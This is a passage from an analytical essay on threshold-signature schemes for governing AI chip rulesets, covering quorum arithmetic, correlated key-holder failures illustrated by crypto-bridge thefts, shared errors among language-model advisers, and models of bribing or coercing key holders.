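The same counting applies to secret extensions of an old ruleset. If a new ruleset needs signatures from k of the n holders and an extension needs e, at least k + e − n holders must sign both. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver signs new rules, so k equals n and at least e approvers must sign both. A secret extension therefore takes a bloc of e, while forcing a lockdown by refusing to extend takes n − e + 1. With seven approvers and e = 4, either action takes at least four approvers.

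### Absent holders

Honest holders may also be unable to sign, because of a war, a cyberattack or a change of government. If u of them are absent, the rest must reach k without them and without the bloc, so k can be at most n − b − u. The requirements become

n ≥ 2b + u + 1 to prevent signing and blocking, and

n ≥ 3b + 2u + 1 to prevent splitting as well.

In the second formula, tolerating each absence requires two more keys. One extra key would make up for the missing signature, but adding a key without raising k reduces the overlap between quorums by one. Adding two keys and raising k by one keeps the overlap unchanged. *A PoW-less Bitcoin with Certified Byzantine Consensus* (2022), which describes a payment network run by a fixed federation, likewise counts crashed machines separately from those that cheat.

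When everyone is present, seven keys with k = 5 withstand any bloc of two. If Brazil is out of reach, the same two holders can block by refusing to sign, because only four signatures remain. Preventing the bloc of four from either signing alone or blocking while one other holder is absent would take ten keys with k = 5. But five is half of ten, so two separate groups could sign opposing rulesets. Preventing that too would take fifteen keys and ten signatures. A holder may also be absent for much longer than a crashed computer usually is, since a government in a civil war might not answer for years.

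### Chips that run by default

So far, blocking has meant preventing a signature, regardless of what the chips do without one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when needed, partly because a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. The proposal is not about shared keys, but a quorum could be given the power to order the slowdown.

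A system in which chips stop by default can give holders the same power as one in which chips run by default. If licences lapse unless three of seven holders renew them, five must refuse before an owner's chips stop, and any three can keep them running. If the chips run until five of seven holders sign a stop order, it again takes five to stop them, and any three can keep them running by refusing to sign. In general, a lapsing licence with threshold k gives each bloc the same power over an owner as a stop order with threshold n − k + 1, where n is the number of holders. Changing the default therefore doesn't protect the seven-key system from the bloc of four, which can always either stop a rival's chips or shield its own members from a penalty, and can do both when k = 4.

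The two designs differ when holders are absent, because an absent holder has the same effect as one who refuses. If two holders in the example above are absent, three refusals are enough to stop the chips under lapsing licences, while under stop orders all five remaining holders must agree to stop a violator.

If any one holder may issue a licence, k is 1 and blocking a licence takes all seven holders. The bloc of four could not switch off Chinese chips, and the other six holders could not stop China from licensing a violator. Splitting is not a concern, because each licence applies to a particular chip and licences do not contradict each other.

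### How large a coalition is likely to be

The formulas give the smallest coalition that can do harm. The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that coalitions tend to be no larger than they need to be. His size principle, as quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* page, is that only minimum winning coalitions form when the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, the participants can pay one another, and all of them are rational and fully informed. An unnecessary member would take a share of the gains and leave one fewer loser to take them from.

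Suppose a winning coalition could extract 12 units of value from each state left out and shared the proceeds equally. With k = 4, four winners would take 36 units from three losers and receive 9 each. With k = 5 they would receive 4.8 each, and with k = 6 only 2. A higher threshold therefore makes exploiting the minority less profitable, and also makes the votes harder to assemble. But it makes blocking easier too, and a small group can demand payment for not blocking. If the bloc of four faced a threshold of five, Riker's principle predicts that it would recruit only one of China, India and Brazil, at the expense of the other two.

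Critics mainly object that real politics seldom meets Riker's conditions. The principle fits coalitions among the factions of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, but in Western Europe minimum winning cabinets have been no more common than cabinets with surplus members. Riker allowed for imperfect information by saying that participants build coalitions as large as they believe they need. That makes the principle more realistic but harder to test, since any surplus member could be insurance against a defection.

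Some rules for AI chips would meet the conditions better than others. A ruleset that prevented a catastrophe would also benefit states outside the coalition, so its supporters would have no reason to keep anyone out. A ruleset that slowed one rival's chips would be much closer to zero-sum. The coalition behind it would probably include little more than the k members it needed and some spares in case a partner changed its mind.

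## When key holders share the same loyalties

A threshold of k keys protects chip owners only if fewer than k holders ever fail together. Designers have to establish that separately, because a list of seven keys does not show who appoints the holders, who pays them or whose software they run. If one minister can dismiss two of the officials who hold keys, their two keys may protect owners no better than one, even if neither official feels any loyalty to the minister.

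### How one shared event changes the odds

Suppose that five of the seven holders in the imaginary system must sign, and that each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, meaning that it signs or refuses to sign on an intruder's instructions. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly five holders fail is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², because there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven. Adding the chances of six and seven failures gives a yearly chance of about 0.00018 that at least five fail, or roughly once in 5,700 years.

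The next calculation adds a 2% chance each year of an event that makes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands fail at once, such as a break-in at a computer network they share. Misuse then requires only one of the other three holders to fail, and the chance that at least one has failed is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. The total chance of misuse becomes 0.02 × 0.271 + 0.98 × 0.00018, which is about 0.0056, or once in 180 years. The table also shows the chance that enough holders fail to block every signature, and the results if six must sign.

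| | Misuse, k = 5 | Blocking, k = 5 | Misuse, k = 6 | Blocking, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.00018 | 0.026 | 0.000006 | 0.15 |
| With the shared event | 0.0056 | 0.045 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |

The shared event makes misuse about 30 times as likely when five must sign. Almost all of that increase comes from allies failing together. The event raises each ally's chance of failing only from 10% to 11.8%, and if all seven holders had an 11.8% chance of failing independently, the chance of five failures would still be only 0.0004. Requiring a sixth signature cuts the chance of misuse to about a tenth, but raises the chance of a blockage to about one in six. Even then, six signatures with the shared event protect less well against misuse than five from independent holders.

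These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a shared event limits the benefit of making each holder more secure. If every holder halved its own chance of failure, to 5%, the chance of misuse would fall almost thirtyfold with independent failures, but only by half, to about 0.003, with the shared event, because most of the remaining danger comes from the event itself.

### What holders can have in common

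Holders may share several of these ties at once.

| What the holders share | What could make them fail together |
|---|---|
| An alliance | Their governments agree to use the keys against a rival |
| An employer or appointing authority | One superior gives them all the same order, or replaces them |
| A jurisdiction | One court order or police raid reaches all their keys |
| A supplier | One maker's signing devices have a flaw or a back door |
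| A source of funding | They all avoid decisions that would displease whoever pays for their work |
| Software | One faulty program accepts a request that they should all reject |
| Advisers | They all receive the same wrong advice about what to sign |

An alliance is easy to see from a list of members, but other ties between key holders may stay hidden until someone inspects their contracts and computers. For example, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. This would make it harder for each approver to cheat, but if one company made all the devices, rival states would share a supplier.

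### Several keys under one authority

The Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, is an early example of a device whose key was split between holders who answered to the same government. Agencies with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt the calls. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) announced that the Secretary of Commerce had approved the underlying standard. The government split each chip's unique 80-bit key into two components, and knowing one component did not make decryption any easier.

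The two escrow agents, NIST (a Commerce Department agency) and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division, each held one component. The government chose them because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly. But both belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president, as did the FBI, which would be requesting keys. The 2-of-2 split could protect callers against a thief or a dishonest clerk in one department, but it was a weak check on the administration. A government working group later considered escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments.

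At the time of the Ronin theft in 2022, one company had a quorum because nobody had cancelled an old permission. Ronin is the blockchain of the video game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held cryptocurrency that players had deposited from another blockchain, Ethereum, and released it when five of nine validators signed. Validators are the computers that check a blockchain's transactions. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another, and in November 2021 it let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a rush of new players. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the arrangement ended that December but the permission remained.

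Sky Mavis therefore appeared to be one signature short of a quorum, but anyone who got into its systems could obtain all five. Attackers got in by deceiving one employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. On 23 March 2022 they took cryptocurrency worth about $625 million, a figure given in Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity's Ronin Network* (2022). The company noticed the theft six days later, after a user could not make a withdrawal.

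Ronin blamed the small number of validators and raised the threshold from five of nine to eight of nine. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the others. The same five signatures would no longer be enough, but any two validators could now halt the bridge, which gave Sky Mavis's four a veto. Ronin also planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100, which would help only if the new ones did not depend on Sky Mavis.

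In a similar theft in 2026, the attacker did not need a key from any outside organisation. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports that a developer's computer held backup copies of seven private keys, which the project had put there by mistake while launching its network. By infecting that computer, the attacker gained full control of the project's systems on two blockchains.

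Multichain, another bridge, split its keys using multi-party computation, the family of techniques that includes threshold signatures. Chinese police detained its chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. When his colleagues contacted the operators of the key-share servers, the operators had lost access. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) reports the team's explanation that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else could log in to.

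Large sums then left Multichain in July. Blockworks' *Multichain* says the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for withdrawals of more than $130 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports instead that the team attributed those withdrawals to an unknown party and said the sister had moved another $107 million to protect it. Whoever moved the money, one man's detention had locked out the honest operators without securing the assets. Governments are unlikely to run their keys from one person's account, but several smaller states might well rent servers from the same cloud company.

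### Honest signers, one mistake

Holders can also fail together while each keeps full control of its own key. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion, at the time the largest theft of its kind. Its wallet required approval from three of six signers, who used a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered the page to display a routine transfer while the three signers approved a different transaction.

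According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, investigators traced the altered page to a computer belonging to one of the supplier's developers. The attackers, from a North Korean group, had written the code to affect only Bybit. Requiring all six signatures would probably not have helped, because the other three signers would have seen the same false page.

Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) describes the transaction, which did not move the money directly, as an update that gave the attackers complete control of the wallet. Petrie and Aarne would allow a firmware update to replace the list of authorised signers, so holders who approved a falsified update could sign away their own powers in the same way. Officials cannot read firmware unaided and would have to trust a program to show them what they were signing.

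The Liquid Network's failure in September 2026 involved more signers and no break-in. Liquid is a faster companion network to Bitcoin. Users lock bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive L-BTC, a substitute they can later exchange for bitcoin. Fifteen companies each hold a key, and eleven must sign each withdrawal. On 6 September someone exploited a software bug to create about 4,000 unbacked L-BTC and exchanged them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million.

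Sawinyh (2026), in *Liquid Network*, explains that the signers agreed because their hardware correctly confirmed that the money was going to an approved address and that the user had destroyed a matching amount of L-BTC. The check on whether that L-BTC should have existed was left to the network's software, Elements, which all fifteen signers ran. A threshold of eleven protects against dishonest or compromised companies, but Sawinyh points out that fifteen honest ones will all sign the same mistake. The signers approved two more withdrawals even after 95% of the reserve had gone.

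Blockstream is the main developer of Elements and one of the fifteen signers, according to Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem*. It formally held one key, but its code determined what the other fourteen signers would accept. Gizmodo quotes the Bitcoin developer Michael Folkson calling the arrangement "effectively single sig", meaning that a single signature controlled it. Even eight years of experience with the keys would not have exposed this weakness, because no key ever failed.

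Narula (2026) writes that even 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference, but notes that some computers on the network were running older versions of Elements without the bug and rejected the false transaction. Under an 11-of-15 rule, any five signers can prevent a withdrawal, so this one would have failed if five of the companies had been running a version without the bug. The network would also have stopped, because each new block of transactions needs eleven signatures too.

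The attackers soon returned 3,400 bitcoin, and by 2 November the reserve was fully restored, as 蕃新聞's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026) reports. A bad ruleset might be harder to undo, because a state could complete a forbidden training run before the holders replaced the ruleset.

Buying hardware from one maker creates the same exposure. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 thieves stole nearly $116 million from more than 5,200 Bitcoin addresses whose owners had stored their keys on Coldcard devices. A sound device can also be altered before it reaches its owner. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* describes Ledger wallets, apparently sold through a single reseller in Southeast Asia, that contained an added chip and antenna for transmitting the owner's secrets. More than 300 wallets lost at least $86 million. Key holders who order signing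 devices from different makers could still be exposed together if they use the same shipping agent or installer.

### Separate programs and separate advisers

One remedy for a failure like Liquid's would be to give the signers programs written by different teams. Engineers have studied this idea, N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers usually calculate its reliability by assuming that independently developed versions will fail independently.

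Knight and Leveson (1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program written by programmers at two universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*) report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. A plausible reason is that some cases are difficult for everyone, so programmers who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

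Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. Three versions that sometimes fail together can still be safer than one, but multiplying their failure rates overstates how safe they are.

Experiments may not be able to show whether very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom. The figure of 0.00018 for seven independent key holders has the same problem, because nobody could watch the system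 for long enough to confirm it.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. But if the same model writes them all, they may share its mistakes.

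Governments might also ask language models whether a proposed ruleset is safe to sign. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In tests of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. They agreed considerably more often, and two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points in these tests and by nearly seven in a separate set of tests covering 349 models. More accurate models had more errors in common, which suggests that using better models would not prevent shared errors.

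Asking several models and following the majority can therefore be less reliable than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Key holders could benefit from correct minority answers by pausing to investigate whenever any model flagged a problem, but this would cause many false alarms.

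The effect is greatest when everyone uses the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This fits a standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. If their advisers' errors were equally correlated, seven key holders who simply followed that advice would also count as about 1.4 independent judges.

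How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This helps explain the errors but matters less for a signing threshold, because a dangerous ruleset that is hard for every model to recognise will get past all of them. The more important limitation is that these studies scored answers to test questions. Officials can question an adviser's reasoning, consult engineers or refuse to sign, and nobody has measured how often they would.

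### Choosing holders who differ

Requiring diverse key holders seems like the natural answer. If unaligned states replaced two of the four allies in the example, the shared event would affect only two holders, and the chance of misuse would fall from 0.0056 to about 0.0003. This calculation may overstate the original group's risk from political ties, because allied governments often disagree and the thefts described above came from shared employers, accounts and programs, not from alliances.

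But those thefts also show that seemingly diverse key holders can share a dependence. Liquid's keys belonged to fifteen companies, and Ronin's fifth key belonged to a separate organisation. Suppose the more diverse group of seven states all use the same signing software, with a 0.5% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in it to mislead all of them. The chance of misuse rises again to about 0.0053, almost the same as before the two allies left. An inspector could not detect this from a membership rule that lists countries, and would have to trace each key to the people who can use it, the machines that store it and the program that displays what the key is about to sign.

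Another objection is that diverse holders may never agree. The next table shows the chance that at least five of seven approve a ruleset if all seven decide independently, and if the four allies always make the same decision.

| Each holder's chance of approving | Seven independent holders | Four allies deciding as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
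| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Independent holders are more likely than holders with shared loyalties to deadlock over a contested ruleset. They are less likely to deadlock over one that most of them favour, because no single refusal removes four votes at once. Deadlock would therefore mainly affect rules that are in real doubt. States chosen because they are rivals could deadlock more often than the table suggests, since one may refuse because another has approved.

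## Buying key holders with bribes, aid and side payments

Key holders with nothing in common may still sign the same ruleset if someone pays them to. A group can cost less to bribe than a single person, so requiring five signatures instead of one does not necessarily make bribery more expensive.

### Paying only for a decisive signature

Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, begins with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build houses on it, which would hurt all three. The sale needs two votes. The developer offers to pay each neighbour slightly more than the harm they would suffer if they vote yes and their vote is pivotal, meaning that it alone decides the outcome. Each neighbour then does at least as well by voting yes, because the payment for a pivotal vote exceeds the harm and any other vote doesn't change the result. All three therefore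 vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal and the developer owes no bribes.

The same offer works on the seven-key system when five holders must sign. Suppose a new ruleset would cost each holder $100 million. A buyer promises each holder who signs $101 million if exactly four others sign and $1 million if not. The $1 million gives holders a reason to sign even if they expect everyone else to refuse.

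| Other holders who sign | Result for a holder who refuses | Result for a holder who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | gains $1 million |
| 4 | 0 | gains $1 million (101 − 100) |
| 5 or 6 | loses $100 million | loses $99 million |

Signing leaves a holder $1 million better off whatever the others do. If all seven sign, each loses $99 million, and the buyer has paid $7 million for a ruleset that does $700 million of harm. The buyer would have had to pay more than $100 million to bribe a single official who held the whole key and faced the same $100 million loss.

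The buyer needs at least six signatures to keep the bill low. If six holders sign, none of them is pivotal and the buyer owes $6 million. If only five sign, all of them are pivotal and the buyer owes $505 million. Riker's size principle predicts that coalitions will avoid surplus members, but an outside buyer has a reason to include one, because a single surplus signature lowers the price of all the others.

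### What unanimity does to the price

If all seven holders must sign, every holder is pivotal whenever the signature is valid, so the buyer has to pay each of them in full, a total of $707 million. Dal Bó finds that the cheap method works under any majority rule except unanimity.

Honest holders can have a similar effect. With a threshold of five, the buyer needs six holders who will take its money, so two holders known to refuse all bribes would push the price back up to $505 million. With a threshold of six, one such holder is enough. But it is hard to know in advance which holders would refuse.

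Unanimity has the opposite effect on the price of a refusal. Suppose that all seven holders must sign an update that would benefit each of them by $100 million, and a buyer wants to stop it. The buyer can promise each of two holders $101 million if that holder alone refuses, and $1 million if others refuse too. Each then gains $1 million more by refusing, whatever the others do, so both refuse and the buyer pays $2 million in total. With a threshold of five, blocking takes three refusals, so the buyer would recruit four holders, one more than needed, for $4 million. Blocking becomes expensive only when it requires every holder to refuse, because the buyer then has no extra holder to recruit.

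In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign new rules, but any one of them can extend the old ones. A buyer would therefore have to pay every approver in full to get a harmful new ruleset passed, or to cause a lockdown by having all extensions refused. Blocking a repair or obtaining a secret extension would be cheap, because the buyer would need only one approver.

### When the cheap offer fails

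Holders must believe that the buyer could pay $505 million if exactly five of them signed, even though it expects to pay $7 million. Dal Bó considers three voters who ignore any set of promises worth more in total than the buyer stands to gain. The buyer can still get its way for almost nothing if its gain exceeds the combined losses of two voters. A buyer known to be wealthy can therefore pay less. A large state or technology company could make a promise that large plausible, although no court would enforce it. Dal Bó assumes that a buyer who expects to deal with many committees will want to be known for keeping its word.

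The buyer also needs to see which holders signed. If it can offer only a fixed sum for each signature, or a payment that depends on whether the ruleset passes, five keys again cost about $500 million. Keeping individual signatures secret can therefore deter a buyer, though it also protects a holder who has taken a bribe.

Even fixed payments can be cheap when holders are unsure how the others will vote. *Buying voters* (2024) describes a committee of three in which two votes are enough to pass a proposal, and each member would suffer a private loss between 0 and 1 if it passed. A member who votes yes changes the result only if exactly one of the others does too. If members vote yes whenever their loss is below some cutoff v, this happens with probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes, which is never more than 8/27. A bribe just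 above 8/27 persuades all three members, at a total cost of about 0.89. Bribing only two members costs 2, because the third votes no. Each of the two then knows that their vote may well be decisive and could demand up to 1.

Penalties raise the price if they depend on what each holder personally signed. Suppose that signing would cost each holder a further $50 million, perhaps through lost trade or votes, whether or not the ruleset took effect. The buyer would have to cover that loss for at least six holders, or $300 million in total. Threatening to dismiss the whole group after a bad decision would achieve much less, because it adds to a loss that all the holders share, and the pivotal offer already lets the buyer avoid paying for shared losses. For the same reason, Dal Bó doubts that high salaries would protect a committee as they might protect a single official.

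Holders who discover the scheme cannot defeat it just by promising one another to refuse, because each still gains by signing. A binding agreement could work, such as one that requires anyone who signs to compensate those who refuse. Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If any one member can demand the switch, a buyer can no longer profit from a decision that does more harm than good. But this gives every member a veto, which a different buyer could pay them to use. If the switch itself needs unanimous consent, the buyer can prevent it by fully compensating one member.

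### Bidding against a rival

The buyer in Dal Bó's model has no competitor. In *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), Groseclose and Snyder model two buyers who bid in turn, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to break up the other's coalition. They find that the cheapest winning coalition is then generally larger than the minimum needed to win.

For example, in the seven-key system, suppose the holders have no opinion about a ruleset and a rival will spend up to $60 million to stop it. If the first buyer pays exactly five holders, the rival has to win back only one, so each of the five must receive $60 million. If the first buyer pays all seven, the rival has to win back three, so $20 million each is enough to make that unaffordable. The table gives the first buyer's total cost for each threshold.

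| Signatures needed | Buying only that many | Buying all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $240 million | $105 million |
| 5 | $300 million | $140 million |
| 6 | $360 million | $210 million |
| 7 | $420 million | $420 million |

A higher threshold makes the first buyer pay more, because the rival needs fewer holders to refuse. But the model assumes that the rival knows about the first offer and has time to respond. If new rules would slow down a state's chips, that state has a strong reason to pay holders to refuse them, but it may not learn of the deal until the rules arrive.

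The political scientist Jeffrey Banks later found a counterexample to one of the 1996 propositions. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) repaired the proposition by assuming that the winning buyer leaves some members of its coalition unpaid. They add that one of Banks's results supports their general claim that minimal coalitions should be rare.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

The best evidence that states pay for votes comes from the United Nations Security Council. Its five permanent members each have a veto. The other ten members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, much like a signing rule that requires nine of fifteen key holders to sign and lets any of five specific holders block the decision.

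*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used the fixed terms of elected Council members to look for vote buying. It compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, after allowing for worldwide and regional trends. American aid between 1946 and 2001 was 59% higher during membership, though that estimate is only weakly significant. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, which could easily be chance.

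The timing of the aid is stronger evidence. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Members received almost no extra American aid in the quietest years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest. Countries campaign for their seats years ahead, so they could hardly have chosen to serve during a crisis. Aid also rose in the year of election and fell back after the term ended. If membership had merely drawn attention to a country's needs, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

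On average, a seat on the UN Security Council brought a typical developing country about $16 million a year in extra aid from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In the busiest years, the figures were $45 million and $8 million. Most of the UN increase came from UNICEF, the children's agency, which Americans had always led.

International lenders show a similar pattern. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examined 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that 34% of elected Council members were under International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes, compared with 28% of other countries. Comparing each country's years on the Council with its other years reduced the difference to 4.2 percentage points. Council members also had fewer conditions attached to their loans, but the loans were no larger. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland,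 2009) found that Council members also received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

Unlike these studies, *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) examined how members voted, using 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Elected members that voted with the United States on every decision in a given year received 42% more American aid, and their IMF and World Bank loans were each 51% larger. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase. For World Bank loans, though, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

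They also found that friendly governments tended to receive American aid directly, while less friendly ones tended to receive loans from the IMF and World Bank, which American voters were less likely to notice. Bangladesh joined the Council in 1978 and began voting against the United States more often in the UN General Assembly. American aid to the country fell in 1979, but IMF commitments to it rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next.

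*Foreign aid funnel?* tested whether the statistical methods exaggerate the effect. It shuffled the dates of Council membership to create plausible false histories, then checked whether the real dates went with unusually high aid. The results largely confirmed the earlier findings. Researchers also dispute how the aid affects the countries that receive it. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, found little support for a claim that the aid harms Council members politically and economically.

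It is harder to show that the payments changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and that sponsors rarely call a vote they expect to lose. Some of the aid may have rewarded governments that already agreed with the United States.

Most of these votes were also not decisive. By one standard measure, the ten elected members together have less than 2% of the Council's voting power. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the United States wants spare votes as insurance, and broad support to make its actions look legitimate. A chip checks only whether enough holders have signed, so a buyer might have less reason to pay for extra signatures, unless they lower the price of the others. But a ruleset that could slow a rival's AI research would be worth far more than most Council resolutions. The aid figures are therefore a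 poor guide to the price of a chip key.

### Recruiting voters and renting votes

A buyer can also bring in new voters. The International Whaling Commission is open to any state that accepts its founding treaty, and critics have long accused Japan of using fisheries aid to recruit small developing countries and secure their votes. Japan has denied buying votes. In 2006 the Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that its ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The ban stayed in force because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, and Japan had not secured that many when it left in 2019.

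Aid and votes could be correlated here even if Japan bought no votes, since some island states with fishing industries might agree with it anyway. Commission members also do not serve fixed terms, so researchers cannot compare aid before, during and after membership, as they can for the Security Council. Even so, the case suggests that if any state can join and receive a chip key, a buyer may find it easier to sponsor new members than to win over existing ones. Setting the signature threshold as a fraction of the membership gives some protection against this, unlike a fixed number of signatures.

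In some blockchain projects, votes are openly for sale. People who own a project's tokens can vote on how it spends its money, and can lend their votes without giving up the tokens. The marketplace LobbyFi sells votes that owners lend to it. In April 2025 a buyer paid about $10,000 there for the votes of roughly 19 million Arbitrum network tokens, worth more than $6 million, and used the votes in an election to an oversight committee.

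Dal Bó's argument helps explain the low price. Each owner holds too few tokens to expect to decide an election, so almost any payment seems better than none. The buyer also doesn't own the tokens, so it loses little if the decision makes them less valuable. A state with one of seven keys is much more likely to decide the outcome, so it would probably ask for more. But it too could rent out its signature while keeping its seat, much as Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf before the Ronin theft.

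### Bribes, compensation and trades

Governments often pay one another to accept agreements, and some of these payments are legitimate. If a safety rule forced Brazil to close a data centre, the other states might reasonably cover its losses. India might support a limit on large training runs in return for an exemption for medical research. Some economists have defended such trades because they let voters give up what matters little to them for what matters more. As Dal Bó notes, however, Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that vote trading can do more harm than good, because each trade can hurt people who took no part in it.

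One way to distinguish compensation from a bribe is to ask whether the payment covers the harm. In the earlier example, the ruleset costs the seven holders $700 million. A buyer that gained $900 million from it could compensate them all and still profit. A buyer that gained only $50 million could not fully compensate them, but could still afford $7 million in pivotal bribes. A rule requiring payments to be public and not to depend on how many others sign would permit the compensation and exclude the pivotal offer.

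This test is incomplete because the people harmed may not hold a key. The UN Charter says that the Security Council acts on behalf of all member states, which is why Kuziemko and Werker treat selling a Council vote as bribery even when the seller's own country benefits. Chip key holders would also make decisions for owners in countries without a key. If five holders accepted generous payments to slow those owners' chips, the deal would be corrupt even if every holder were satisfied.

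A bribe to an official who controls a national key could be far smaller than the payment the state would demand, because the official bears only a tiny part of a loss that falls on the whole country.

### What a buyer could offer for a chip key

Aid would tempt only some holders. Dreher and colleagues found that Council seats were linked to IMF programmes only in low- and middle-income countries. In the imaginary system, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands would have little use for such loans. Choosing rich states as key holders would make aid less effective but would not rule out other kinds of payment.

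A buyer could pay in computing power, which rich states might want. It could offer time in its data centres and stop providing it if the key holder later failed to sign as the buyer wished, much as the IMF pays out loans in instalments. Chips are less suitable because a buyer can't easily take them back. Access to an advanced AI model could also be withdrawn at any time, and giving it to one more customer costs the developer relatively little. A government that did not want to be seen paying a rival could arrange for a company to offer the rival a favourable contract, just as the United States appears to have used international lenders.

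The ruleset itself could contain the payment. Suppose five holders sign a version that exempts a type of chip found mainly in their own data centres. They benefit as soon as the new rules take effect, so none of them has to trust a buyer's promise. Anyone could read the exemption, but it might look like an ordinary technical detail.

A threatened state might value a promise of military protection more than any amount of computing power. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) links a seat on the Council to greater security and less conflict, which suggests that members' rewards may go beyond money. But a state can't credibly grant and cancel an alliance from one signature to the next. Protection is therefore better suited to securing a holder's general loyalty, and hinting that it might end is already a form of coercion.

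## Coercion of key holders by a great power

A great power can threaten many key holders at once, including rich ones that no aid programme would tempt. It must pay for every bribe that works, whereas a threat burdens it mainly when the threat fails, because it must then punish the holder or lose credibility.

### When a holder gives in

In a simple model, a holder yields when the expected loss from punishment exceeds the value it places on refusing. The expected loss is the damage the punishment would do multiplied by the chance that the coercer would carry it out. The value of refusing includes the harm refusal would prevent and the reputation the holder would preserve.

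Suppose the United States wants a ruleset that slows Chinese chips, and five of the seven key holders in the imaginary system must sign it. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Holder | Threatened loss | Value of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 15 | signs |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 20 | signs |
| Netherlands | 40 | 10 | signs |
| India | 25 | 40 | refuses |
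| Brazil | 20 | 25 | refuses |
| China | 60 | 500 | refuses |

Counting its own key, the United States has four signatures and needs one more. Brazil is the easiest holder to coerce, because a threat worth just over $5 billion more would change its decision. To block a ruleset instead, the United States would need only two other holders to refuse with it.

A coercer needs k holders to sign and n − k + 1 to block, the same as any bloc, but if it holds a key itself, it needs to coerce one fewer holder in either case.

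| Signatures needed, k (of 7) | Other holders to coerce for a signature | Other holders to coerce to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
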